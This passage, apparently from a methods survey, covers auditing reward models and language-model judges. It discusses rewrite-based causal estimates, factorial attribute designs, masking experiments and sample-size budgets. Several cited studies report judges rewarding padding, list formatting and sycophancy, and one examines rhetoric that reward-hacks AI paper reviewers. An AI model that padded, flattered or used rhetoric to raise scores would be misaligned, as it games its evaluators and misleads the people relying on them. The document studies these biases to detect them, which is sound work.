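Reber and colleagues then applied the method to leading open reward models. The naive estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than the RATE estimates, while those for sentiment were smaller. They conclude that the apparent preference for long responses may be mainly an artifact of naive comparisons. One of the models had been trained to correct several biases of another, including length bias. Judging by the RATE estimates, it reduced length bias less than it first appeared to, and it may have started penalising complexity.

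Their printed samples help show where the difference comes from. One short answer about computer storage began "Pros for ssd's:" and scored 0.134. A longer rewrite also corrected the punctuation and scored 0.174. When the language model shortened that rewrite, the score fell only to 0.163, so about three quarters of the gain was unrelated to length. Across the eight sampled answers in that set, the average effect of length is 0.014 with the naive method, 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight answers are far too few to estimate the effect, but they show how much the choice of method can change the result.

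Reward models do respond to length, but their preference depends on whether the extra words add information or only padding. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested these separately on five language models that compare two responses. It reports that three models preferred padded responses, one preferred the shorter version and one was nearly neutral. All five usually preferred a complete response to a truncated one.

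In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE's double rewrite with an instruction that amounted to a request for padding. They tested four reward models and three language model judges on five attributes: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time and the version with a list 89.5% of the time.

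They also asked people to judge 100 pairs for each attribute, with three judgements per pair, because RATE measures whether an attribute raises the score, not whether it should. People mostly shared the strong preference for lists, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half.

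The reward models and people chose the sycophantic version of a response at about the same rate, but they disagreed on roughly 40% of the pairs. An audit that compared only the overall rates would have missed this disagreement. The language models acting as judges had a clearer bias, choosing the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

### Pairs that differ in more than one way

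*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses language models to rate the quality of rewrites from 1 to 10. With a direct instruction, rewrites that added an attribute averaged 9.38, while those that removed one averaged 7.97. A second rater gave 9.44 and 8.43. Removing an attribute therefore seems harder than adding one, and RATE's first assumption rules out this sort of difference. If a rewrite leaves a fifth of the flattery in place and the score rises steadily with flattery, the estimated effect will be about a fifth too small. A more elaborate rewriting procedure raised the first rater's average for removal to 9.32, so careful instructions can fix much of the problem.

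Rewriting can also raise scores regardless of the instruction. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) examines language models that review scientific papers. Among papers with low original ratings, the average presentation score rose from 2.650 to 2.842 when a language model made the rhetoric about evidence more positive, and to 2.900 when it made that rhetoric more negative. Some of the increase may be regression to the mean, since papers chosen for their low ratings tend to do better on a second assessment. The positive rewrites scored 0.058 lower on average than the negative ones, but someone who had tested only the positive rewrites would probably have concluded that confident rhetoric raises scores.

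*VoirDire* (2026), a paper on combining the verdicts of language model judges, separates two kinds of error in a rewrite. Some errors change the quality the judge is supposed to assess, as when "able" became "unable". Others are side effects such as tidier formatting. RATE can cancel side effects that are equally common in both directions, but it can't cancel a loss of quality that occurs in only one direction. An auditor should therefore check a sample of rewrites for changes in meaning, even when using RATE. *VoirDire* suggests that some errors can remain after these checks, as long as they are small compared with the intended change.

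Some requests can't produce a sensible pair. Reber and colleagues found that neutral questions, for example, have no clear sentiment to reverse. In a question about folding clothes, two rewrites changed "the same size" to "annoyingly the same size".

There is also a more basic difficulty with holding everything else fixed. Ben-Michael and Branson (2026), in *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments*, point out that the words of a text determine whether it has an attribute. No text can have exactly the same words both with and without profanity. An experimenter can only hold some summary of the text fixed, such as its topic and tone. Write $\phi$ for that summary and $\mu(w, \phi)$ for the average outcome among texts that share it and have attribute value $w$. The effect they define is

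$$\tau = E_{\phi \sim P^*}\big[\mu(1,\phi) - \mu(0,\phi)\big]$$

where $P^*$ is the mix of texts that the experimenter cares about. If the summary left out tone, the estimate might include the effect of tone. If it recorded every word, there would be nothing left to compare. The answer also depends on $P^*$, so an effect measured on film reviews need not hold for medical advice.

*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) distinguishes the effect of an attribute alone from its "natural" effect, which includes whatever usually comes with it. An auditor who claims that a reward model rewards flattery needs to measure the effect of flattery alone. The natural effect may be a better guide to what training will produce, because a language model that learns to flatter will probably also become wordier and more enthusiastic.

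### Switching several attributes at once

The experiments so far change one attribute at a time. A reverse correlation experiment would change several at once, at random. The experimenter would choose a list of attributes, flip a coin for each, ask a language model to rewrite the response to match, and regress the reward model's score on the coin flips. The calculation is the same as for bubbles, with attributes in place of sentences. As of December 2026, searches have found no published study that does all of this with a reward model.

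With four attributes, such as length, flattery, hedging and list formatting, there are 16 possible versions of each response. That is few enough to write and score them all. Let $s_j$ be +1 when attribute $j$ is on and −1 when it is off. The regression is

$$r = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j s_j + \sum_{j<k} \beta_{jk}\, s_j s_k + \dots$$

It has 16 coefficients: the mean, four for single attributes, six for pairs, four for triples and one for all four together. The main effect of an attribute, $2\beta_j$, is the mean score of the eight versions that have it minus the mean score of the eight that don't. Every score contributes to every main effect, so accidental differences between rewrites partly average out.

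To see what the interactions add, suppose the scores for two of the attributes are as follows, averaged over the other two.

| | No flattery | Flattery | Effect of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedging | 2.0 | 2.6 | +0.6 |
| Hedging | 1.4 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

The main effect of flattery is 0.2, the average of its effects with and without hedging. An experimenter who changed only flattery would find an effect of 0.6 when starting from confident responses and −0.2 when starting from hedged ones. The full design shows that flattery helps confident responses and slightly hurts hedged ones.

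The main effect of one attribute still depends on how often the other is present. If only 10% of a language model's responses contain hedging, flattery would raise the average score by 0.52 points, not 0.2. Knowing the interaction lets researchers calculate this without rerunning the experiment.

As with rewriting twice, all 16 versions in this design should be rewrites, including the one whose attributes match the original. Otherwise, that version would keep its typos while the other 15 lost theirs. At the prices Reber and colleagues paid, rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice costs about $60, so 16 versions of each would cost roughly $480.

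Even though the coin flips are independent, the resulting attributes may be correlated. For example, asking for hedging usually makes a response longer. Suppose it adds 20 words, while the instruction to lengthen a response adds 100 words and raises the score by half a point. If the score rises linearly with length, about 0.1 points of the apparent effect of hedging comes from the extra words. The experimenter should measure the length of each version and report these unintended changes. Replacing the coin flips with the measured attributes in the regression would bring back the original problem, because only the coin flips are random.

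### Existing experiments that come close

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) seems to be the nearest equivalent for reward models. For each of 1,327 prompts, it has a correct and an incorrect response (or a suitable and an unsuitable one, for safety questions), each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. It tests whether reward models score the correct response higher in all nine combinations of styles.

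When the incorrect response had the more elaborate style, a leading reward model at the time scored the correct one higher in only 46.6% of cases, slightly worse than guessing. In one example, a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a further clause to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66, higher than that of the correct sentence.

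The example leaves out the correct sentence with the extra clause, so we can't tell whether the clause would have helped it as much. The full dataset contains correct and incorrect responses in every style, but it has no short responses with Markdown, so it can't show whether the effect of formatting depends on length. Liu and colleagues report accuracy instead of effects on the score, although anyone with the raw scores could fit the regression.

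The rewriting is less balanced than RATE would require. The Markdown versions are mostly original text from GPT-4o, the plain versions are rewrites of those, and the short versions are summaries of the plain ones. Differences between styles therefore also reflect how many times the language model processed the text. The summaries also lose information, since correct answers in the chat category shrank from 351 tokens to 40 on average. Researchers still use the benchmark to test methods for removing bias from reward models, as in *Patterning in Practice* (2026). It works well for testing whether style can outweigh substance, but less well for measuring the separate effect of each attribute.

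Social scientists have long used the full design on people. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between profiles, such as job applicants or political candidates, whose attributes the researcher sets at random (*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, 2026). Researchers usually estimate the average marginal component effect, which is the change in the probability of choosing a profile when one attribute changes, averaged over the other attributes.

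Several recent studies apply such designs to language models, though not to the quality of responses. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) treats language models as customers choosing among hotels. It counts an attribute as having no effect only if a test shows that the effect is smaller than 1.5 percentage points in either direction. An auditor should adopt a similar rule, because a small experiment could miss even a clear preference for flattery in a reward model. The hotel study can also express an attribute's effect as an equivalent change in price. For a reward model, the equivalent might be the number of extra words that would raise the score by the same amount.

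*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compares how people and language models rate short descriptions with varying attributes, and regresses the ratings on those attributes. Repeated ratings of the same description are not independent, and the analysis accounts for this. Ratings of sixteen versions of one response need a similar adjustment, because the versions share whatever is unusual about the prompt.

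*Judge AI* (Posner, 2026) reports an experiment in which a language model decided a legal case. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant was and how strongly precedent supported one side. In the initial tests, GPT-4o behaved more like law students than like the human judges in earlier studies. The students had been more likely than the judges to follow precedent and less influenced by sympathy.

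Automated scoring of computer-generated 3D scenes shows most clearly why interactions matter. *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners* (2026) reports an experiment that varied a caption's wording and the camera angle, giving 1,200 scored combinations. The caption had a large effect, and the camera angle had no clear effect on average. But the interaction between them was clearly negative, so the effect of the angle depended on the caption, which testing each factor separately could not have revealed.

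### Weights from responses nobody altered

Labelling the attributes of existing responses takes much less work than rewriting them. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 language models to compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict each model's overall choices from its own attribute judgements. The regressions predicted about 82% of the choices. Each model's weights were similar across different halves of the data, but weights differed considerably between models. One model gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

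These weights help predict and compare the models' preferences, but they don't show how those preferences would change if someone made a response more empathetic. Empathetic responses may also be clearer or more detailed in ways that the 87 attributes don't fully capture. A model might also rate a response as clearer because it already prefers it. Cao and Liu's team partly addressed this by fitting every model's weights to one shared set of attribute judgements, and the weights still differed between models.

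Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, state the general problem precisely. They define a reward model's linear reliance on a list of attributes $\Phi$ as

$$g = \big(E[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\, E[\Phi\, r]$$

which is the ordinary regression formula. Like weights estimated from natural stimuli, $g$ depends on the collection of responses as well as on the reward model. Independent coin flips simplify the calculation. The matrix $E[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]$ becomes the identity, and each weight is just the average of the switch times the score. The weights can still change with the original responses, but correlations among the listed attributes no longer affect them.

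Lamparth and colleagues also give a practical reason to study several attributes together. In one of their experiments, a length penalty shortened a language model's responses as intended, but it also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions, which an audit of length alone would have missed.

### Only what is on the list

The main drawback of working with attributes is that someone has to name them first. A classification image can reveal a mark that nobody suspected, as it did when Borji and Lin planted an x in their training images. An experiment that varies length, flattery, hedging and lists can only measure the effects of those four. An auditor would probably not have thought to test a pair of asterisks around "LOVE", although they nearly doubled the word's score in one reward model. Language models can propose attributes, but the experiment still tests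 only those on the resulting list.

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) examines language model judges that compared responses using five stated criteria. On average, the scores on those criteria left about 55% of the variation in the overall verdicts unexplained, even when the regression allowed for curves and interactions. Some of that could be random variation in the judges' answers. With a standard reward model, a similar gap would instead mean that the criteria were incomplete or the regression was too simple.

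Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, raise the same concern about methods that train reward models to ignore a fixed list of irrelevant features. Their method instead pairs two answers with an unrelated question and trains the reward model to treat the answers as tied. The reward model can then learn to ignore differences that nobody has named. This helps someone build a reward model, but it doesn't show an auditor which features an existing one rewards.

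An auditor can find out how incomplete the list is by using the fitted effects to predict score differences between ordinary responses to the same prompt, then reading the pairs with the largest errors. If many of the responses that score higher than predicted end by offering further help, for example, that offer could become the fifth switch. This brings back some of the open-ended search, but it relies on a person noticing what the responses have in common.

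## How many trials text requires

About fifty scores can be enough to identify the most important sentence in one response. A general claim about what a reward model rewards may require hundreds of prompts, and listing every interaction among the tokens on a single page is infeasible unless most of the interactions are close to zero. The number of trials needed depends less on the length of the text than on how strongly its parts interact and how much an effect varies between prompts.

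### The cost of one weight

The text version of bubbles compares the mean scores with and without a part. If each part stays with probability 0.5, each mean rests on about $n/2$ scores after $n$ trials. Let $s$ be the spread (standard deviation) of scores caused by everything except that part. The variances of the two means add up, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n/2} + \frac{s^2}{n/2}} = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

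A response might have ten sentences, one worth 1.0 point and nine worth 0.5 points each. A sentence worth $a$ points that appears half the time adds $a^2/4$ to the variance of the scores. The nine half-point sentences together add $9 \times 0.25/4 = 0.5625$, so the standard deviation they contribute, $s$, is 0.75. Estimating the value of the one-point sentence with a standard error of 0.2 then takes $(2 \times 0.75 / 0.2)^2$, or about 56 trials. A standard error of 0.1 takes four times as many, 225.

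Smaller parts need more trials because each one has a smaller effect on the reward. If $d$ parts all add the same amount, estimating each part's effect with a standard error of one fifth of that effect takes $25(d-1)$ trials. That is 225 trials for ten equal sentences and 7,475 for 300 equal tokens.

Raising the probability of keeping a part to 0.9 doesn't change these figures. Fewer trials hide any given part, but the other parts also vary less, and the two changes cancel when effects simply add up. A probability of 0.9 requires more trials than 0.5 only when the spread comes from something the masks don't control, and then it requires about 2.8 times as many.

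### Ten weights from eleven masks

Most of the spread in this example isn't really noise, because the experimenter knows which sentences each trial showed. A regression that estimates all ten weights together can account for it. If effects only add up and the scorer is deterministic, the score is

$$r = b_0 + b_1 m_1 + \dots + b_{10} m_{10}$$

which has eleven unknowns. Eleven independent masks give eleven equations and therefore every weight exactly. The simplest choice is the complete response plus ten versions that each lack one sentence.

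A human judge would need more trials than a reward model. If a person's ratings of the same text varied by 0.75 points from one occasion to the next, regression would remove the effect of the other sentences but not this variation, and the experimenter would still need 50 or 60 trials. For a reward model, the number of trials needed depends on interactions between sentences and on variation between prompts.

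Interactions between parts of a text act as noise in a regression that includes only single parts. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, measured how much of the variation in a language model's output such a regression can predict when random parts of the input are missing. It predicted 84% of the variation in a sentiment classifier's output for film reviews of 8 to 15 words, and 59% for reviews of more than 1,000 words. For questions whose answers combine facts from several sentences, it predicted 38% when the source text had 8 to 15 sentences.

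The number of trials needed depends on these percentages. Suppose the scores have a total spread of one point and the auditor wants a standard error of 0.1. If single parts predict 84% of the variation, leaving 16% unexplained, the auditor needs about 64 trials. If they predict 38%, the auditor needs about 250. Nobody seems to have published the percentage for a reward model.

### Counting interactions

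A response of 300 tokens has $300 \times 299/2 = 44{,}850$ pairs and about 4.5 million triples. An ordinary regression on single tokens and pairs has 45,151 unknowns, counting the constant, so it needs at least that many trials. Even then the weights are exact only if no three tokens interact.

Masking whole sentences requires far fewer trials. A ten-sentence text has only 1,024 possible masks, so a reward model can score all of them, which gives interactions of every size without sampling error. Scoring every mask becomes impractical fairly soon as texts get longer, since a twenty-sentence text has more than a million.

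Each interaction is also harder to measure than a single effect. It is a difference between two differences, such as the effect of sentence A when B is present minus its effect when B is absent. The experimenter has to split the trials into four groups instead of two, and the standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{4 \times \frac{s^2}{n/4}} = \frac{4s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Estimating an interaction as precisely as a single effect takes four times as many trials. If the interaction is half as large as the single effect, detecting it as clearly takes sixteen times as many.

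### When only a few parts matter

An auditor needs far fewer trials if most weights are zero. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 tokens affects the score. Each random mask keeps about half the tokens, and the auditor can tell from the score whether the important one was among them. Every trial therefore rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates. After ten trials about one wrong candidate is left on average, and after 17 the chance that any is left is below 1%. Doubling the length of the text adds one more trial.

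The general result is known as sparse recovery. If $k$ of $d$ possible effects matter, the number of trials grows roughly in proportion to $k \log d$. The usual way to find the effects is LASSO, a regression that penalises the total size of the weights:

$$\min_{b} \; \sum_{t} \Big(r_t - b_0 - \sum_i b_i m_{ti}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |b_i|$$

Here $t$ runs over the trials, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the penalty pushes weights towards zero. A weight stays nonzero only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty it adds.

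Adding every pair to a list of 300 tokens makes the list about 150 times as long, but the natural logarithm of its length rises only from 5.7 to 10.7. By the formula, the search then needs less than twice as many trials if the same number of effects matter. However, the formula leaves out a constant that grows when the effects are small compared with the remaining noise.

Whether a reward model's weights are sparse is an empirical question. A general preference for length would make them dense, with a small weight on every token. An auditor could handle this case by adding the number of tokens shown as a separate input, so that one weight replaces 300. Preferences for coherence or a consistent tone would be harder to summarise this way.

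### Trial numbers on real text

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, used LASSO to find which sentences of a source document lead a language model to write a particular statement. In each trial, they removed a random half of the document and recorded how likely the model was to write that statement. In one example, 32 trials were enough to identify the two sentences out of 98 that mattered.

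They then tested the method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 trials, it matched or outperformed removing each sentence once, as well as methods based on attention, gradients or textual similarity. The number of trials saved depends on the length of the document. The Wikipedia articles averaged 166 sentences, so 32 trials is about a fifth of the number needed to remove each sentence in turn. The news articles averaged only 32 sentences, so the method saved no trials.

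The method predicted the effects of removing single words less accurately than those of removing sentences, though it still matched or beat the alternatives. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say it may need more trials for words. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once, or that words depend on one another more than sentences do. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also applies LASSO to tokens, on the grounds that language models often rely on only a few parts of their input.

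SPEX, a method from Kang and colleagues, searches for interactions without listing them all. It measures the same kind of weight as the regression on switched attributes. It chooses masks so that the possible interactions fall at random into a few hundred bins, and the scores give the total weight in each bin. When a bin holds only one large interaction, a further set of masks identifies the parts involved, using an error-correcting code.

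With reviews of 256 to 511 words, SPEX found about 100 interactions that together predicted 76% of the variation, compared with 62% for single words. The gain was much larger on the questions with 8 to 15 sentences of source text, where the figure rose from 38% to 87%. But running many trials doesn't guarantee a good description of the scorer. On a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic, with passages of 256 to 511 words, interactions raised the figure only from 44% to 48%, even with more than 35,000 trials.

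In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of trials by using another regularity, that when a group of parts has a large interaction, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. In tests on sentiment and image captions, removing one member from a large interaction left another large one more than 80% of the time. They fit small decision trees to the scores, because trees build up interactions one part at a time, and then read the interactions off the trees. This took about a tenth as many trials as SPEX for equally accurate predictions, and about 200 weights were enough.

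The two methods set their budgets differently. The ranges below are those the researchers tested, so they don't guarantee any particular accuracy.

| Parts | SPEX | ProxySPEX |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,008 to 16,128 | 66 to 266 |
| 100 | 1,968 to 31,488 | 1,329 to 5,315 |
| 300 | 2,208 to 35,328 | 4,937 to 19,749 |

A text divided into ten parts has 1,024 possible masks. Even the smallest SPEX budget is close to that number, so an auditor may as well score every mask.

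Decision trees can miss an interaction when the features involved have no simpler effects on the score. An apology that raises the score of refusals and lowers the score of ordinary answers may have no average effect, but trees could still find the interaction if refusing changes the score by itself. If neither apologising nor refusing had an average effect, trees would probably miss it. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that their method does worse on interactions without these simpler effects.

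More recent work also finds sparse interactions in language models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses only the largest 3% to 5% of interactions to closely reproduce a model's output on every masked version of an input. The number of interactions this requires can still be large for long inputs, because 3% of the possible interactions is about 31 for an input with ten parts but more than 31,000 for one with twenty.

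*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) sets out conditions under which interactions are sparse and checks for sparsity on 20 prompts per setting. Two of the conditions are that very large groups of parts don't interact and that, on average, showing more of the input increases support for the model's answer. A reward model might break the second condition, since an added sentence may be padding or a mistake that lowers the score.

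### More prompts instead of more masks

A precise result for one response may not apply to any other. Flattery might raise the reward for feedback on a poem by two points but lower it by one for advice about chest pain. Variation between prompts limits how precisely an auditor can estimate the average effect across them, and using more masks per response can't remove that limit.

Let $\tau$ be the spread of the true effect across prompts, $J$ the number of prompts and $M$ the number of masks on each. The standard error of the average effect is

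$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{J} + \frac{4s^2}{JM}}$$

More masks shrink only the second term. With $\tau = 1.0$ and 100 prompts, the standard error can't fall below 0.1. At $s = 0.75$, going from 56 to 1,000 masks per prompt takes 94,400 more scores and lowers the standard error only from 0.102 to 0.1001. Using the original 5,600 scores on 1,400 prompts with four masks each would lower it to 0.033.

Adding a prompt can take more work than adding a mask, because someone may have to collect suitable responses or check rewrites. If preparing one prompt takes as many resources as computing 100 scores, the most efficient design in this example uses 15 masks per prompt.

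A general claim also requires features that different responses share. The fourth sentence of one answer is unrelated to the fourth sentence of another, so averaging their weights would measure only the effect of position. The auditor has to label the parts before averaging, for example as flattery or hedging, or rewrite responses to vary whole attributes. Either way, the auditor should compare only responses to the same prompt.

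For scale, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library that adapts language model interpretability tools to reward models, tests two reward models on about 695 response pairs each. With one prompt per pair and an effect whose standard deviation across prompts was 1.0, that sample would give a standard error of about 0.04. An 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.2 at the usual 5% significance level would require about 200 prompts.

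Even a precisely measured average can hide many prompts where the effect reverses. If the effect is normally distributed across prompts with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.0, it is negative on about 42% of them. An auditor should therefore also report the variation and look for what distinguishes the prompts where the effect reverses.

### Ways to save trials

Scoring each mask together with its opposite, which shows exactly the parts the first one hides, is one of the easiest improvements. A product of two switches stays the same when both change sign, so every pair interaction cancels when the experimenter subtracts one score from the other. Only single effects and interactions among odd numbers of parts remain. Social psychologists use a similar design when they show two copies of a face, one with a noise pattern and one with its negative, and ask which looks more trustworthy.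 This method works only when masks keep each part with probability 0.5, and it can't measure pair interactions.

Grouping tokens into phrases reduces the number of weights and pairs. Sixty phrases of five tokens have 1,770 pairs, against 44,850 for the 300 tokens. A milder version keeps the tokens separate but assumes that neighbouring weights are similar, as researchers do with sound. This seems riskier for text because neighbouring words, such as "not" and "good" in "not good", may need very different weights, and smoothing would make their estimated weights too similar.

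An experimenter can also test large parts of a text first, then divide only those that matter. *AttriBoT* (2024) includes a hierarchical method like this. If a text has 15 sentences of 20 tokens each, only 3 sentences matter, and effects only add up, then 16 scores identify those sentences and another 61 give the weights of their 60 tokens. Testing all 300 tokens would take 301 scores. But if a sentence contains a compliment that adds a point and a spelling mistake that subtracts one, it has no overall effect, and the search would miss both.

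Another approach is to add noise to a small set of learned features. *Learning visual biases from human imagination* sampled 150,000 points of random noise in feature spaces that computer-vision systems use, turned each point into a picture, and asked online workers whether they saw a particular object. At ten cents per 100 pictures, that is $150 for one object. Noise in these feature spaces produced shapes that people could interpret, which ordinary pixel noise almost never does. The resulting averages worked as crude object detectors. For televisions, the average from one set of features had an average precision of 23.8%, against 2.6% by chance.

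The equivalent for text would be to vary perhaps 50 numerical features and have a language model write a response to match them. This would require estimating far fewer weights than varying 300 tokens would. However, the features and the language model would limit how the responses could vary, and an auditor might struggle to describe what a given feature means.

Adaptive designs choose each trial based on earlier scores. Experiments with bubbles already do this in a simple way when they adjust the number of openings. Kang and colleagues fix all their masks in advance and mention adaptive choice as future work. Adaptive choice would let an auditor stop testing parts that clearly have no effect and spend the remaining trials on uncertain ones. The gain isn't always large, since finding one important token among 1,000 takes about ten trials even with a perfect adaptive search. Adaptive choice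 also makes ordinary significance tests unreliable, because earlier results influence which data the auditor collects.

Gradients can provide a first guess at which tokens matter, using little computation. One backward pass through a reward model estimates the effect of small changes to every token at once, and an auditor can then test the most promising tokens with real edits. *AttriBoT* also saves computation by using smaller language models to approximate a larger one, though the results are less accurate.

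Rough predictions of the reward model's scores can save trials without biasing the estimate. The auditor calculates the effect from predictions for thousands of masks, which may take almost no compute, then uses real trials only to measure the difference between the predictions and the real scores. If predictions and real scores have a correlation of 0.8, suitably scaled predictions account for 64% of the variance, so the auditor needs only about 36% as many real scores. Poor predictions make the method less useful but don't change what it estimates on average.

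### False positives

Testing 300 tokens that have no effect at the 5% level yields about 15 false positives. Testing all 44,850 pairs of them yields about 2,240. This happens even if the reward model has no random noise, because interactions between tokens and the choice of masks still make the estimates vary.

The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For 300 tokens, an estimate then has to be about 3.8 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, and keeping an 80% chance of detecting a real effect takes about 2.7 times as many trials. For all pairs of tokens, the threshold rises to 4.9 standard errors, and keeping the same chance of detection takes about 4.2 times as many trials as a single test of one pair. These increases are small enough to make the correction practical.

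Retesting the apparent discoveries on new masks is often easier. If 15 of them are false, on average fewer than one would pass a second test at the 5% level. New trials also give less biased estimates of effect size, since tokens that stood out the first time probably did so partly by luck. Retesting also makes it safe to search adaptively.

*Quantifying the informational value of classification images* (Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues, 2019) describes two tests for locating signal in a classification image. The pixel test suits a strong effect in a small area, and the cluster test suits a weaker effect spread over a larger area. For text, a cluster might be a run of neighbouring tokens with weights of the same sign. Both tests require choices about smoothing, and the cluster test also requires a threshold for what counts as part of a cluster.

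Brinkman and colleagues were concerned that averaging noise always produces an image, even if the participant answered at random. Their own measure, infoVal, uses the overall strength of the image. It squares the value of every pixel, adds the squares and takes the square root to get a length $x$. It then compares this with the lengths from 10,000 simulated participants who guess on every trial:

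$$\text{infoVal} = \frac{x_{\text{observed}} - \text{median}(x_{\text{simulated}})}{\sigma_{\text{simulated}}}$$

A value above 1.96 suggests the participant wasn't guessing. In simulations, the false positive rate was 4.8%, close to the intended 5%. Later work found an error in how those simulations calculated the measure, which affected both the error rates and the chance of detecting a real signal, so the exact figures aren't reliable.

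A reward model doesn't answer at random, so comparing it with random answers is less useful. An auditor can instead shuffle the scores among the masks within each prompt, estimate all the weights again and record the largest. After repeating this thousands of times, they would accept a weight from the unshuffled scores only if it exceeded the recorded weight in at least 95% of the shuffles. This accounts for all 300 tests together and requires no additional scores.

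Social psychologists often average the images from many participants and then ask new people to rate the averages, for example on how trustworthy or criminal a face looks. Cone et al. (2020), in *Type I Error Is Inflated in the Two-Phase Reverse Correlation Procedure*, report that this produces too many false positives.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose two groups of participants imagine faces in exactly the same way, but chance makes their average images differ in apparent trustworthiness, typically by 0.2 points. The researchers ask 200 people to rate both images, and the difference between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 1.0. The standard error is 0.07, small enough for the raters to detect a difference caused only by noise in the images. A standard test would find a significant difference about 51% of the time instead of 5%. With 50 raters the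 rate would be about 26%, so recruiting more raters makes the problem worse.

When a study has only one image per group, it is a mistake to treat each rater as new evidence about the groups. An auditor would make the same mistake by scoring one flattering response under 10,000 masks and treating every mask as new evidence about flattery in general. To test a general claim, the auditor should calculate one effect per prompt and base the standard error on how much those effects vary.

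### Rough budgets

The estimates below use masks that keep each part with probability 0.5, except in the last two rows, which use rewrites. None includes a correction for multiple tests. They also assume that the features of interest appear often enough to measure, but rare features may not when the variation is random.

| Target | Scores | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of ten sentences, exactly | 11 | One response; effects only add up |
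| Effect of one sentence, standard error 0.2 | 56 | One response; other sources of variation have a spread of 0.75 |
| Interaction of two sentences, standard error 0.2 | 225 | The same |
| All interactions among ten sentences, exactly | 1,024 | One response; every possible mask |
| Effects of 300 tokens, exactly | 301 | One response; effects only add up |
| Effects of 300 tokens, each to a fifth of its size | 7,475 | One response; equal effects that add up; simple difference in means |
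| Effects of 300 tokens and all their pairs, exactly | 45,151 | One response; no interactions among three or more tokens |
| The largest effects and interactions among 300 tokens | About 4,900 to 19,700 | One response; few large interactions, with smaller ones inside them; range tested by Butler and colleagues |
| Average effect of one attribute, standard error 0.1 | 200 | 100 prompts with two rewrites each; measured effects vary by 1.0 between prompts |
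| Average effects of four attributes, standard error 0.1 | 1,600 | 100 prompts with all 16 versions; the same variation |

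## Comparison with attribution methods and learned explanations

An attribution method divides a model's output among the parts of its input. Several well-known methods hide random parts of the input and relate the output to what remains. Bubbles does the same, so the relationships between these methods are exact and fairly easy to derive. Other methods use the network's internals or describe its preferences in words. They can find features that random variation would probably miss, but most need a further experiment to show that a feature changes the score.

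### Gradients

The method that needs the least computation multiplies the gradient of the score with respect to each token's embedding by the embedding itself, then adds up the products to get one number per token. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the reward model, however long the response is. The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so the method can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Suppose a score rises by one point as an input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, so the method attributes nothing to the input even though it raised the score by a full point.

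Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, deals with this by following a straight line from a baseline $x'$, such as embeddings of all zeros, to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the average slope between 0 and 2 is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the input's attribution is the full one point. The attributions always add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's.

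Like integrated gradients, a classification image with Gaussian noise averages gradients, but over points scattered around the response instead of along a line from a baseline to the response. With text, both averages include embeddings that match no actual words. Integrated gradients needs the reward model's weights, and the choice of baseline can change its result.

### Deletion, RISE and LIME

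Leave-one-out deletion removes each part of the response in turn and records how much the score falls. A response of $n$ parts requires $n+1$ scores. In the earlier example, sentences A and B each state the answer, which earns 2 points whether one or both are present, and the flattering sentence C earns 1. Leave-one-out gives A, B and C values of 0, 0 and 1, which the bubbles method also approaches as $p$ nears 1.

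RISE, a method from 2018 for image networks, hides random parts of a picture and gives each location the average output over the trials that showed it. The original bubbles calculation does the same, with correct answers in place of the network's output. At $p = 0.5$, RISE gives A, B and C 2.5 each. A filler sentence would get 2.0, the mean of all the scores, so the numbers are hard to interpret until someone subtracts that mean. For any part $i$,

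$$\hat\beta_i = \frac{E[r \mid m_i = 1] - E[r]}{1-p}$$

which turns 2.5 into an effect of 1 and 2.0 into an effect of 0. If every part has the same probability of staying, RISE and the text version of bubbles therefore rank the parts identically.

LIME, from 2016, fits a linear regression of the output on the masks and gives more weight to versions that are closer to the original. If it weights all masks equally and each part stays with probability 0.5, its coefficients estimate the same effects as bubbles. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) uses a regression of this kind and reports much more accurate estimates than simple averaging for the same number of model evaluations. The weighting also has a simple interpretation in one case. Suppose the weight falls by the same factor $c$ for every hidden part. The weighted regression then estimates the effects that bubbles would find with

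$$p = \frac{1}{1+c}$$

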